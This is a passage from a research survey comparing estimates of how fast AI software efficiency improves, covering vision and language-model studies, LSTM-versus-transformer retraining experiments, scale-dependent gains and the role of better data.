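| Training compute of milestone models | 1.39 | 0.67 | 0.38 |

None of these measures of effort is right. Start-up investment pays for much besides vision research, and the compute of milestone models isn't the total that researchers used for experiments. The measures give values of r from 0.38 to 3.2, on both sides of the threshold of 1, for what is supposed to be one field in one decade. In the shortcut, r is above 1 whenever effort takes longer to double than efficiency does, so whether r exceeds 1 depends on which kind of effort we count. The number of authors doubled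 about every 13 months, while compute doubled every six.

### Separating scientists from compute

Besiroglu and colleagues estimated how much a project's compute and the strength of its research team each contribute to the size of its advance. They studied 96 systems for classifying images on ImageNet and 40 for detecting objects in photographs.

One measure of an advance compares a system's accuracy with that of the baseline models researchers were using at the time. It adds the logarithm of the factor by which accuracy rose to the logarithm of the factor by which errors fell. Going from 80 to 90 per cent accuracy, for example, scores ln(90/80) + ln(20/10), or about 0.81, most of it from halving the errors.

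To measure the strength of a team, they trained a neural network on 49,251 machine-learning papers to predict each paper's citations and the standing of its journal or conference from its authors' track records. The network compressed the information about each paper's authors into one number, which they used as their measure of "human capital". On papers not used in training, this number explained over 55 per cent of the variation in those outcomes, about four to five times as much as common measures such as past citations.

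In the estimates that pool both tasks, 1 per cent more compute went with 0.15 to 0.18 per cent faster progress, and 1 per cent more human capital with 0.28 to 0.30 per cent. At the lower figures, doubling compute alone would raise the pace by about 11 per cent, doubling human capital by 21 per cent, and doubling both by 34 per cent. The last figure is close to the 31 per cent for doubling the number of tests in Stockfish, but it describes enlarging one project, not running more projects at once. Human capital has no natural unit, so doubling it doesn't necessarily mean hiring twice as many people.

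The pooled elasticities imply that an efficient laboratory would spend 34 to 37 per cent of its budget on compute. Separate estimates for the two tasks range from 29 per cent for image classification to 44 per cent for object detection. In most American science and engineering, equipment accounts for less than 20 per cent of research spending. Besiroglu and colleagues also estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other, and got values close to 1. At that value, a laboratory can make up for a shortage of compute with more or better scientists, although it needs more and more of them as compute gets scarcer. The estimate comes from the mixes of people and compute that vision teams used, so it is weak evidence about a laboratory with millions of AI researchers and the same chips as before.

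The study compares projects from the same year, which could all build on the same published ideas. This separates the effect of more effort from that of better starting knowledge, but the study can't show how quickly ideas get harder to find, so it gives no value for r by itself. It can still suggest how to weight the two inputs in the shortcut. With about two thirds of the weight on authors and one third on compute, effort in vision grew by roughly 0.89 log points a year. That gives an r of about 1.0 with the nine-month doubling time and 0.6 with the 16-month one.

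The weight on compute is probably too high for this purpose. Besiroglu and colleagues measured progress by accuracy, and a larger training run makes a network more accurate even if its developers have no new ideas, so some of the apparent return to compute must come from scale rather than research. But their measure of human capital draws on the funding and ranking of researchers' institutions, so the weight on researchers may partly reflect what their laboratories could afford. If the bias from scale is larger, researchers should get more weight, and r for vision rises back towards 1.45, or towards 0.82 with the slower doubling time.

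## Language models: how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls

Hernandez and Brown could retrain old image networks and compare them with new ones. That is much harder for language models because a single training run of a leading model is so expensive. Researchers therefore mostly infer how fast the software improved from the published release dates, training compute and test scores of existing models. Their central estimates range from just under threefold to almost 60-fold a year. All of these estimates are for the compute used to train a model, not to run it.

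### Two methods and a shared problem

One method is to pick an ability level, as Hernandez and Brown did with AlexNet's accuracy, and look for models that reached it with less training compute than any model before them. This doesn't require a theory of how compute produces ability. But few models set a new record at any given level, so each trend line is based on only a few points.

The other method fits an equation to all the models at once. A simple version is

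ability = constant + k · ln(training compute) + b · year

Here k describes how much ability improves with more compute and the same software, and b is the yearly improvement from better software at the same compute. As in the vision model, the rate of progress is b/k, so efficiency grows by a factor of e^(b/k) a year.

The difficulty is that compute and software have improved together. If compute grows at a steady rate, ability rises each year by k times that rate, plus b. The data then reveal the sum but not its two parts. Rearranging gives

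growth of efficiency = (growth of ability / k) − growth of compute

so the answer depends on k, which researchers must find some other way.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) constructed an ability scale on which the best models gain about 0.55 units a year. Suppose training compute doubles every six months, which is growth of 1.39 log points a year. The table shows what different values of k would then imply.

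| k | Yearly gain in ability from compute | Yearly gain from software | Growth of efficiency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 24-fold |
| 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 6-fold |
| 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 3-fold |
| 0.40 | 0.55 | 0 | none |

All four rows fit the same steady trend equally well. To choose between them, researchers need models that depart from that trend, such as small recent models or very large old ones. Small recent models exist, but nobody in 2018 trained a model with 2025 levels of compute. Much of the disagreement between the estimates comes from where they get k.

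*Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) notes that algorithmic progress could mean either how much more compute the methods of 2020 would need to match the models of 2024, or how much less the methods of 2024 would need to match the models of 2020. The two measures agree only if better software saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which the simple equation assumes.

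### The starting point: about threefold a year

The usual reference is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which measures ability by loss on three standard collections of text. Loss is lower when a model predicts the next piece of text better. Two of the collections are drawn from Wikipedia, and the third is the Penn Treebank. The dataset covers more than 400 models, of which about 231, from 2012 to 2023, had all the necessary details. The main analysis used at most three models from each paper, which excluded about 50 of these.

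Their equation extends a known relationship between loss, model size and data:

loss = a / (N · e^(n·t))^p + c / (D · e^(d·t))^q

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), D is the amount of training text, and t is time in years. Better software makes each parameter more effective at a yearly rate n, and each piece of text more effective at a yearly rate d. Like k above, the exponents p and q determine how much a larger model or more text helps. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so efficiency grows at the rate n + d.

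Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95 per cent interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is a 2.7-fold gain a year (1.8 to 6.4), which later authors round to three. They also compared about 90 versions of the equation they fitted by how well each predicted results for models left out of the fit. The ten best gave a similar median of 7.8 months, but a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. Epoch AI reports a later recalculation with updated data, which gave a 95 per cent interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

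The trend implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, but no comparison in the data shows even a 10,000-fold gain. Narrower questions are also hard to answer with these data. For example, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues repeated the analysis without transformers, the network design that has dominated the field since 2017. The halving time hardly changed, at 8.8 months, but the interval ran from minus 30.6 to 34.8 months. Negative values would mean that software was getting worse, so the analysis couldn't rule that out.

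### What if some laboratories have better software?

The equation treats all developers as having equally good software at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this could seriously distort the result, because developers choose how much data and compute to use based partly on how good their software is.

Suppose a company with excellent software can beat its rivals with a modest amount of data, so it uses no more. Its rivals use much more data to make up for worse software. In a comparison of their models, extra data then seems to help very little. The fitted exponent is too low, and the equation overstates software's share of progress over time. If the companies with the best software also use the most data, the bias is in the opposite direction. Whitfill finds both cases plausible.

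Controlled experiments that vary the amount of data give an exponent q of about 0.37, while Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues got about 0.04. At first pass, this suggests that they overstated the growth rate ninefold, which would lengthen the halving time in their headline result from eight months to more than six years.

Whitfill himself warns that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons, and Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their dataset. Whitfill's formula implies that, for selection alone to lower the exponent from 0.37 to 0.04, a developer that used ten times as much data as its contemporaries would typically have to get about an eighth as much out of each piece of text. That seems too extreme for selection to be the whole explanation.

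A less extreme bias would still matter. Whitfill simulated data in which the true rate of progress was 45 per cent a year. The estimate was 93 per cent when software quality and the amount of data had a correlation of −0.5, and 16.5 per cent when the correlation was +0.5. These numbers depend on how much he assumed software quality varies. In a survey for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, the joint first author of the 2024 study, has since called the objection potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

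### Getting k from families of models

One way around the problem is to estimate k from models that share the same software, as two of the newer estimates do. Developers often release a family of models in several sizes, trained with the same methods and data, so differences within the family should come from compute.

Ho, Denain and colleagues started by putting models on a common scale. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, quickly become too easy, so researchers can't use one of them to compare models many years apart. They assumed instead that each model has one level of ability and each benchmark one level of difficulty:

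score = σ(slope · (ability − difficulty))

σ is again the logistic function, so a model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. The fit uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On the resulting ability scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 from March 2023 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65. The Epoch Capabilities Index is a rescaled version that Epoch AI keeps up to date.

Only three model families had enough data to estimate k. All three are from Meta's Llama series and have four models each, so the estimate rests on a small sample from one company. The average k of 0.168 and a yearly software gain of 0.297 give efficiency growth of e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold a year. Estimates for the individual families vary widely, from about fourfold for Llama 2 and fivefold for Llama to 20-fold for Llama 3.1, and their intervals together cover everything from no progress to 50-fold.

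Ho, Denain and colleagues couldn't explain why k was so low for Llama 3.1. Part of the reason may be that Meta trained all sizes of the model on the same text. Extra compute helps less when a developer enlarges only the model than when the data grows too, which lowers k and makes software progress look faster.

They also estimated k in two ways that use many more models. The first fitted ability to compute across all models and ignored the dates. It gave a k of 0.22 and efficiency growth of 2.7-fold a year when they followed the most capable models, or 3.5-fold when they followed those with the best software. But newer models have both more compute and better software, so this method attributes some of the software's gains to compute. The second was an ordinary least-squares fit of the simple equation, with the date included. It gave growth of 20-fold a year, with an interval of 7 to 40.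 That is about seven times the first method's lower estimate, from almost the same data. Including the date should remove the bias, but k then depends on the limited differences in compute between models released at about the same time.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, instead measured ability by the "time horizon" from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a human would need for the software tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Using the Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model families, they estimated that 1 per cent more training compute lengthens the horizon by about 0.45 per cent. To adjust for unbalanced increases, they replaced each model's compute with the amount that a balanced training run would have needed to reach the same loss.

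Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew by 1.19 log points a year. Dividing by the elasticity of 0.454 gives about 2.6 log points of annual growth in effective compute. After subtracting the growth in training compute, Whitfill and colleagues get 1.265 log points a year, or 3.5-fold, with a 95 per cent interval of 2 to 37. The central estimate is close to the 2024 result. However, they didn't have METR's measurements for many of the models used to estimate the elasticity. They inferred Qwen's time horizons from other benchmarks and measured Llama's less carefully than METR usually would.

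### Training for the test

All these estimates would be too high if developers had become better at preparing models for benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues looked for this by comparing benchmarks that leading laboratories report in their own publications with benchmarks that they don't. Laboratories have more reason to train for the benchmarks they report. Among benchmarks from 2024 onwards, models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported ones. That is less than three months of progress at the frontier, and chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

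The test compared only 9 benchmarks with 10 others, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also measured the size of the gap, while a growth estimate depends on how quickly the gap opened. If the gap opened gradually over five years, correcting for it would lower the estimate only from sixfold to about fivefold a year. If it all opened in one year, the estimate for that year would fall to about threefold. Ho thinks training for benchmarks should make us only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because models generalise to some extent.

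### Following the cheapest models

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses the method that needs no k. Its author, Aaron Scher, took training compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which averages ten widely used benchmarks. For each of a series of scores, he tracked the models that reached it with the least training compute between March 2023 and September 2025. The compute needed fell by a median of 16-fold a year, and by a weighted average of 57-fold a year when Scher gave more weight to the score levels he trusted more.

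The weighted average differs from the median largely because of a single level. At a score of 45, the fitted line falls roughly 300-fold in under seven months, or 30,000-fold when scaled to a year. Without that level, the weighted average would be about 25-fold. The median is therefore a better summary, but the spread is still worrying because the other levels range from twofold to 210-fold. The lowest figure comes from just two models released five weeks apart.

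Ho, Denain and colleagues had tried something similar on their own ability scale and found gains of 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10. Overlapping ability bands sometimes gave very different results, such as 400-fold for the band from 1.2 to 1.5 and 10-fold for the band from 1.4 to 1.7. The width of the bands is part of the problem. With a k of 0.168, a model at the top of a band needs six times as much compute as one at the bottom, even with identical software. If an early model is near the top and a later one is near the bottom, software can therefore appear to have improved sixfold when it has not improved.

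Short intervals make such errors much worse. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. The two companies probably had software of different quality all along, but treating the difference as one month of progress would imply a gain of 5^12, or about 240 million-fold, a year. Even a twofold error in one model's estimated compute becomes a 4,096-fold error in the yearly rate if the models are a month apart, compared with 1.4-fold if they are two years apart.

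Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected that Scher's results came mainly from Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B. He argued that their developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match them with less. Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, and Shah withdrew the claim. He still considered the result too high, because later models are more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks, but he agreed that threefold was too low for this kind of progress. He forecast that the minimum compute needed to score 65 would fall about 13-fold in the year to September 2026.

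The data also leave out many leading models whose developers don't disclose their training compute, which can make the measured fall either too steep or too shallow. OpenAI's o1 reached Grok 3's level earlier and may well have used less compute. If Scher had been able to include it, the line at that level would have started lower and fallen less steeply. But if the missing models are later, more efficient ones, the true fall is steeper than the measured one. Shah expects missing models to hide part of the fall more often than they exaggerate it.

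### Catching up is easier than leading

Scher distinguishes catch-up progress from frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to repeat something a model has already done. Frontier progress is the improvement in the best models that comes from better software, at a given amount of compute. His 16-fold and 57-fold figures describe only catch-up progress.

Developers who are catching up to an existing model know that the goal is possible, and they may know something about how others reached it. They can also use distillation, training a small model on the output of a larger one. An early example was DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the abilities of the language model BERT with about 3 per cent of its training compute, according to Epoch AI. The usual accounting counts only that 3 per cent and leaves out the compute used to train BERT. A laboratory that already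 has the best model can't copy a better one, so gains of this sort are little evidence of how fast the frontier would move if compute stayed fixed.

Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main analysis. Including these models changed the estimate only from sixfold to about fivefold, which suggests that distillation doesn't explain most of the measured progress. But developers rarely disclose whether they used distillation, so some distilled models probably remained in the data. Many recent models also learned from text generated by other models, and outsiders can't tell how much of it they used.

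### One comparison in detail

Comparing GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b avoids some of these problems. OpenAI introduced GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, in 2020 and released gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. The two models took about the same training compute, according to Epoch AI, but the newer one does far better on MMLU, a benchmark of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects.

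The newer model is much smaller than GPT-3. It has 20.9 billion parameters, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* report, but only 3.6 billion are active when it processes a given piece of text. Training compute is roughly proportional to active parameters times the amount of training text, so the compute used for GPT-3 could train the newer model on about 49 times as much text.

To turn the higher score into an efficiency gain, we need to know how much compute the older methods would have needed to reach it. Epoch AI estimates this from the scores of other GPT models that had no special training in reasoning, and gets a gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year, which compounds to between 37-fold and 4,300-fold over the roughly five years between the models. Most of the uncertainty comes from extending the older trend to a score far above GPT-3's. A twofold error in the compute of either model, spread over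 that period, would change the yearly rate by only about 14 per cent.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, though. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has a section on training the models to reason, and a model that reasons uses more compute for each answer. Some of the apparent reduction in training compute may therefore be offset by greater compute in use. A commenter on Scher's post also pointed out that OpenAI could have distilled gpt-oss-20b from a larger model.

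### Post-training, and a possible speed-up since 2024

Reasoning is one product of post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model after it has learned to predict text. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues deliberately left this stage out of their estimate. The newer estimates include some of its benefits, because post-training raises benchmark scores. But there is too little public information about how much compute it uses to measure its efficiency properly.

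Ho's survey for Epoch AI lists three attempts to put a number on post-training gains:

- Davidson and colleagues (2023) found that individual techniques were usually worth as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute.
- Ho and Berg (2025) estimated that early reasoning models gained about tenfold in efficiency on difficult science and mathematics questions.
- Anthropic's safety policy mentions a threefold gain a year, as an informal estimate without an explanation.

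Only the last of the three is a yearly rate, and Ho doesn't think it was meant to be taken seriously. The other two describe single steps, whose gains don't necessarily add up, because a technique that helps one model may add little to a model that already uses a different technique.

The rise of reasoning models could help explain why the 2024 study, with data up to 2023, found slower progress than Scher did for 2023 to 2025. Ho, Denain and colleagues searched their ability scores for a change in trend and found one in April 2024, when the yearly gain at the frontier rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units. If k was 0.168 throughout and compute kept doubling every six months, efficiency growth would have risen from twofold a year, close to the 2024 estimate, to about 15-fold, close to Scher's median.

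That match could be a coincidence. When Ho, Denain and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with no speed-up, it falsely detected a speed-up 38 per cent of the time on average, and the change in the real data fell just short of their own threshold. Reasoning models also get some of their ability from extra compute when they are used, which the simple equation wrongly treats as more efficient training. METR's data also suggest a speed-up, as the time horizon's doubling time may have shortened from seven months to four in 2024. But reasoning models cause the same problem for the time horizon, so it can't be used to work out how much of the change came from software.

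### A best guess of tenfold

In February 2026 Ho's own best guess was that efficiency grows about tenfold a year once all training is included, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. He added that the numbers might change from day to day. Scher expected 20-fold catch-up progress overall, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200. The table lists these estimates alongside the measurements.

| Estimate | Method | Gain per year | Range |
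|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Equation, text prediction to 2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.4 (95%) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Equation, time horizons | 3.5-fold | 2 to 37 (95%) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Equation, k from model families | 6-fold | 1 to 50 (across families) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Equation, least squares | 20-fold | 7 to 40 (95%) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Cheapest models, median | 10-fold | 2 to 400 (across levels) |
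| Scher | Cheapest models, median | 16-fold | 2 to 30,000 (across levels) |
| Ho, February 2026 | Judgement | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |

Ho argues that different methods would be unlikely to agree on rapid progress by chance. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in the same month, similarly compares the 2024 estimate with a guess of fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and a threefold rate that other researchers derived from falling prices.

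The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Scher; Whitfill and colleagues; and Ho, Denain and colleagues all used Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, so an error there would affect all three. Amodei could draw on information that outsiders lack, but he offered only a guess. Cunningham and colleagues' more recent figure for matching GPT-2 works out at about 2.5-fold a year. It concerns a low, fixed level of ability, so it neither supports nor contradicts a faster rate for today's models.

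Progress of at least twofold a year seems likely, and tenfold is a reasonable guess for recent years if we count post-training and accept that some of the gain may be catch-up. The evidence for tenfold is weaker for the frontier alone. The rate we choose affects estimates of r, because the growth-ratio shortcut uses growth in log points, and tenfold a year is about twice as many log points as threefold.

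A tenfold gain each year would also mean that the software behind DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, was about a million times more efficient than that of GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. Ho finds this hard to believe because the two designs don't look different enough. Ho suspects that much of the gain came from better data and from a few changes that save more compute in larger models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that, at a very small scale, the total gain over a network design that predates the transformer was only 7.9-fold.

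## Retraining old designs: how far the gains come from scale and data

The 7.9-fold figure comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025, revised 2026), for which Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT trained old and new designs themselves instead of comparing published models. The older design is the LSTM, a network that reads text one piece at a time and keeps a running memory of fixed size. The newer one, the transformer, can look back at every earlier piece directly. The researchers trained both on the same collection of web text, so better data can't explain the difference between them.

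### Swapping components one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, about 50,000 times smaller than GPT-3. They replaced one component at a time, usually with an older alternative, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

| Component | Older version | Newer version | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
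| How the network rescales its internal signals | after each layer | before each layer | 1.87-fold |
| Rule for updating the parameters | SGD | AdamW | 1.67-fold |
| How the network marks word order | sinusoidal | rotary | 1.44-fold |
| Function applied inside each layer | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17-fold |
| Schedule for the size of the updates | several compared | | under 1.05-fold |

These gains don't multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four post-2017 changes at once, they expected a 3.55-fold loss of efficiency but found only a 1.33-fold loss. For the whole step from the LSTM to the modern transformer, the separate gains multiply to 21.7-fold, but the measured gain is 7.9-fold. They attribute this to the parts of a design working best together, so that an old part does more harm in a modern network than it did in its original one. The 1.33-fold figure, which comes from lines fitted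 to many training runs, is uncertain because individual runs give 2.7-fold.

Estimates for three other innovations come from published work. Mixture of experts, in which only part of the network is active for each piece of text, may give up to a twofold gain, better ways of splitting text into pieces a 1.68-fold gain, and better selection of training data up to a threefold gain. Even with these included, the total gain at small scale is below a hundredfold, whereas the trend in the 2024 study of language models implied a 22,000-fold gain.

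### The transformer's steeper line

The missing gains could come from scale-dependent innovations, meaning changes that save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. To look for them, Gundlach and colleagues trained three families of models in a range of sizes: modern transformers, LSTMs, and "retro" transformers with the four newer components reversed. For each family they fitted

loss − 1.9 = a · (training compute)^(−s)

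The 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. On logarithmic axes the equation gives a straight line with slope s. The fitted slopes were 0.093 for modern transformers, 0.089 for retro transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. Doubling the compute therefore removes about 6 per cent of the avoidable loss in a modern transformer but only 4.5 per cent in an LSTM.

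To turn the slopes into an efficiency gain, we can set the two losses equal. The LSTM then needs compute proportional to the transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. The gain is the ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's, so it is proportional to the transformer's compute raised to the power 0.39. Training the transformer with ten times as much compute makes the gain about 2.4 times larger.

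The transformer's advantage over the LSTM also grew with scale in the experiments. In the first version of the paper, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at about 10^15 arithmetic operations (FLOP) of training compute, and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16. The revised version gives 7.9 and 29 for the same two levels of loss.

Modern and retro transformers have such similar slopes that Gundlach and colleagues treat the four newer components as equally useful at every scale. This is only roughly true, because the small difference in slope would nearly double the gain over six orders of magnitude.

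Gundlach and colleagues count one other change as scale-dependent, a change in how developers divide compute between model size and training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any increase on size, so that ten times the compute would go into a model 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that size and text should grow about equally. Gundlach and colleagues calculated from the Chinchilla formula that this change reduces the compute needed 3.7-fold for a typical 2023 budget, and by more for larger budgets, but they didn't test this by experiment. They also don't know how many developers had followed the 2020 advice, so part of the calculated gain may come from correcting a mistake that few developers made.

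### Why the totals range from 3,360-fold to over 20,000-fold

Gundlach and colleagues then combined the fitted lines, the Chinchilla saving, a twofold gain for mixture of experts and the smaller changes. They calculated the total at the compute level of notable models in a given year, a level that has grown about fourfold annually. The paper's two versions give different totals, and the first version gives totals for two different years.

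| | First version, 2025 compute | First version, 2023 compute | Revised version, 2023 compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain over the LSTM | 21,400-fold | 6,930-fold | 3,360-fold |
| LSTM to early transformer | 846-fold | | 352-fold |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | nearly 10-fold | | 3.7-fold |
| Share of the two changes (in logarithms) | 91% | 89% | 88% |
| Gain per year since 2012 | 2.15-fold | 2.23-fold | 2.1-fold |

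The "over 20,000-fold" figure in Anson Ho's survey for Epoch AI comes from the first column. Ho quotes it beside a yearly rate of 2.23-fold, which comes from the second column, though the difference is slight. Cunningham and colleagues cite the paper for rates of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier.

The revision halved the total for 2023 even though the measured gaps had become larger. This is partly because the gap widened less between the two levels of loss, by 3.7-fold instead of 4.1-fold. That small change matters because the results are extrapolated to budgets of 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP, while the LSTM experiments in the first version stayed below 10^17. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips, and the largest transformer had 29 million parameters.

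Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the slopes matter by making the difference between them 25 per cent larger or smaller. When they kept the loss at 10^16 FLOP as measured, the 2023 total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. When they also let that loss change, the total ranged from 17-fold to 2.2 million-fold. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the total in every case, so that conclusion is much more reliable than the size of the total.

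The LSTM's slope is probably the least reliable part of the comparison. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale up transformers but have published little on scaling LSTMs, and tuning can matter a great deal. For example, turning off dropout, a technique that discourages a network from memorising its training text, lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Better tuning might give LSTMs a steeper slope and shrink the gap. However, all the models processed only 128 tokens, or short pieces of text, at a time. Longer passages would probably favour the transformer, because the LSTM has to fit all earlier text into a small, fixed-size memory.

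Other studies offer some support for the fitted lines at intermediate scales. The lines put the transformer's advantage at about 77-fold for 2017 budgets. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had attributed a gain of about 60-fold to the transformer, and Sanderson and colleagues (2025) estimated 20-fold to 50-fold at around 10^19 FLOP. Beyond that level, the total depends entirely on the fitted lines.

The 22,000-fold trend is also still 6.5 times the revised total from these experiments. Multiplying that total by the published estimates for text splitting and data selection would narrow the gap to a factor of 1.3. But the experiments showed that separate gains don't multiply, and both totals are so uncertain that a close match would mean little.

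### How one old idea can look like many new ones

When ability is plotted against training compute, a new method may follow a steeper line than an old one. The efficiency gain at any level of ability is the horizontal distance between the two lines, which starts small and becomes large as training runs grow.

Suppose researchers discover the new method and then find nothing else, while their employers buy more chips every year. Each new model lies further along the steep line, where the gap from the old line is wider. Anyone who compares the new models with the old method will measure steady growth in efficiency, and could easily mistake the effect of adding chips to one discovery for a series of discoveries.

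This effect is large with the slopes for LSTMs and transformers. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, a gain proportional to compute raised to the power 0.39 grows about 1.7-fold a year. In the first version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues got a similar 63 per cent a year when they compared a modern mixture-of-experts transformer, whose design didn't change, with LSTMs. Compared with an ordinary transformer, the same series of models had a constant twofold advantage, so it showed no progress. A fast rate relative to an old method therefore doesn't guarantee improvement over current methods.

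The revised totals show the same effect. Without mixture of experts, the modern transformer's advantage rises from 77-fold at 2017 budgets to about 1,700-fold at 2023 budgets. Both figures compare the same two designs, so the whole 22-fold increase comes from the larger compute budget.

The growth-ratio shortcut for r attributes all growth in efficiency to research effort. Suppose efficiency rises threefold a year, or by 1.10 log points, and research effort grows by 0.7. The shortcut gives an r of about 1.6. If 0.55 of the 1.10 log points come from scaling up an old idea, research accounts for only the other 0.55, and r falls to about 0.8. The threshold of 1 applies to fixed hardware, where the gains from scaling would disappear. Ho considers this a serious flaw in existing estimates of r, and it made him think runaway software progress is less likely, though still possible.

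### When ability can't outrun compute

An appendix by Cunningham and colleagues takes scale dependence to an extreme. Write T for training compute. Researchers usually assume that

ability = A · T

and work out A by dividing ability by T. Cunningham and colleagues consider a different rule,

ability = min(A, T) · T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. If T is 100 and A is 10, ability is 1,000, and doubling A doubles it. When A reaches 100, ability is 10,000, and further increases in A add nothing. With fixed compute, ability can never exceed T². If T then doubles and A is at least 200, ability quadruples.

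Someone who used the first formula when the second was true could be badly misled. Once A is larger than T, dividing ability by compute gives T, so measured efficiency would grow exactly as fast as the compute budget, regardless of what researchers did. AI systems that took over the research might raise A a thousandfold, but ability wouldn't rise until more chips were available.

Real methods don't have such a sharp limit. The transformer was already several times as efficient as the LSTM in the smallest experiments. Cunningham and colleagues also call the evidence against the first formula conclusive, which seems too strong for a result that depends on the slope of small LSTMs. Droppo and Elibol (2021) found a steeper line for transformers than for LSTMs in speech modelling, but several other studies that Gundlach and colleagues review found that network design hardly affected the slope.

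Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the past may be a poor guide to future progress even if the evidence is right. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute each year. They had little reason to look for methods that need far more compute than anyone had, and couldn't have tested them. If compute stopped growing, or if an AI system had to improve itself on fixed hardware, research might shift to methods that get more out of small training runs, as it already has to some extent in university groups. Economists call this "directed technical change".

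Ho doubts that large gains at fixed compute are easy to find, because researchers would otherwise have found them already. If Cunningham and colleagues are right, many of those researchers were looking elsewhere. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments can't settle this, because they mostly tested changes that successful large models had adopted, which would probably exclude a method that helps only in small runs. Still, researchers with small budgets have had good reason to look for such methods for years, so the lack of a famous example is some evidence that the methods are hard to find. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from the research group Forethought, describes scale dependence as part of a plausible argument either for or against runaway software progress, depending on the rest of the model.

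### The case for better data

The transformer's steeper line may help explain the result of the 2024 study, whose data go back to 2012. It doesn't explain the faster rates researchers have measured since 2023, because those compare transformers with other transformers. Newer methods may also depend on scale. Khatri and colleagues (2025), whom Ho cites, found that some changes to reinforcement learning steepen the training curve. But Ho points out that models improved a good deal in the year before his February 2026 survey without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data is a more likely reason than scale.

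Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued that better data accounts for much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. His main example compares Llama 2 (2023) with Qwen3 (2025). He considers their designs and training methods practically identical, yet Qwen3 is far more capable. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on ordinary web pages, while Alibaba trained Qwen3 on large amounts of mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions generated by other AI models. He also points to the Phi models, which improved substantially at a fixed size and amount of compute.

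His other evidence is how much AI laboratories spend on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, apparently mostly from AI laboratories. The laboratories pay doctors and scientists to write questions with worked answers, and build copies of websites where models can practise tasks. This spending shows that developers think data is valuable, but it doesn't show how much compute the data saves.

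Millidge acknowledged that his case was informal, calling the evidence "theoretically just vibes". The Qwen3 comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of data quality, because Qwen3's dataset was larger as well as better. By "better" data he largely means data that resembles the tasks people care about, including benchmarks. Some of the progress from data is therefore a shift of ability towards what researchers measure, and Llama 2 might do better than Qwen3 on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008. That shift needn't count against the progress here, because an AI researcher needs mathematics and code more than old forum posts.

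Ho considers distillation and synthetic data the strongest part of the argument. A few gains as large as DistilBERT's would account for several orders of magnitude. But studies that tried to leave out distilled models still found rapid progress, and Ho isn't convinced that these gains are large enough to explain it. His 2024 study attributed most of the efficiency gain to better use of data rather than of parameters. He considers that weak evidence, since small changes in how the team fitted the equation sometimes reversed the result.

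### Old designs with new data

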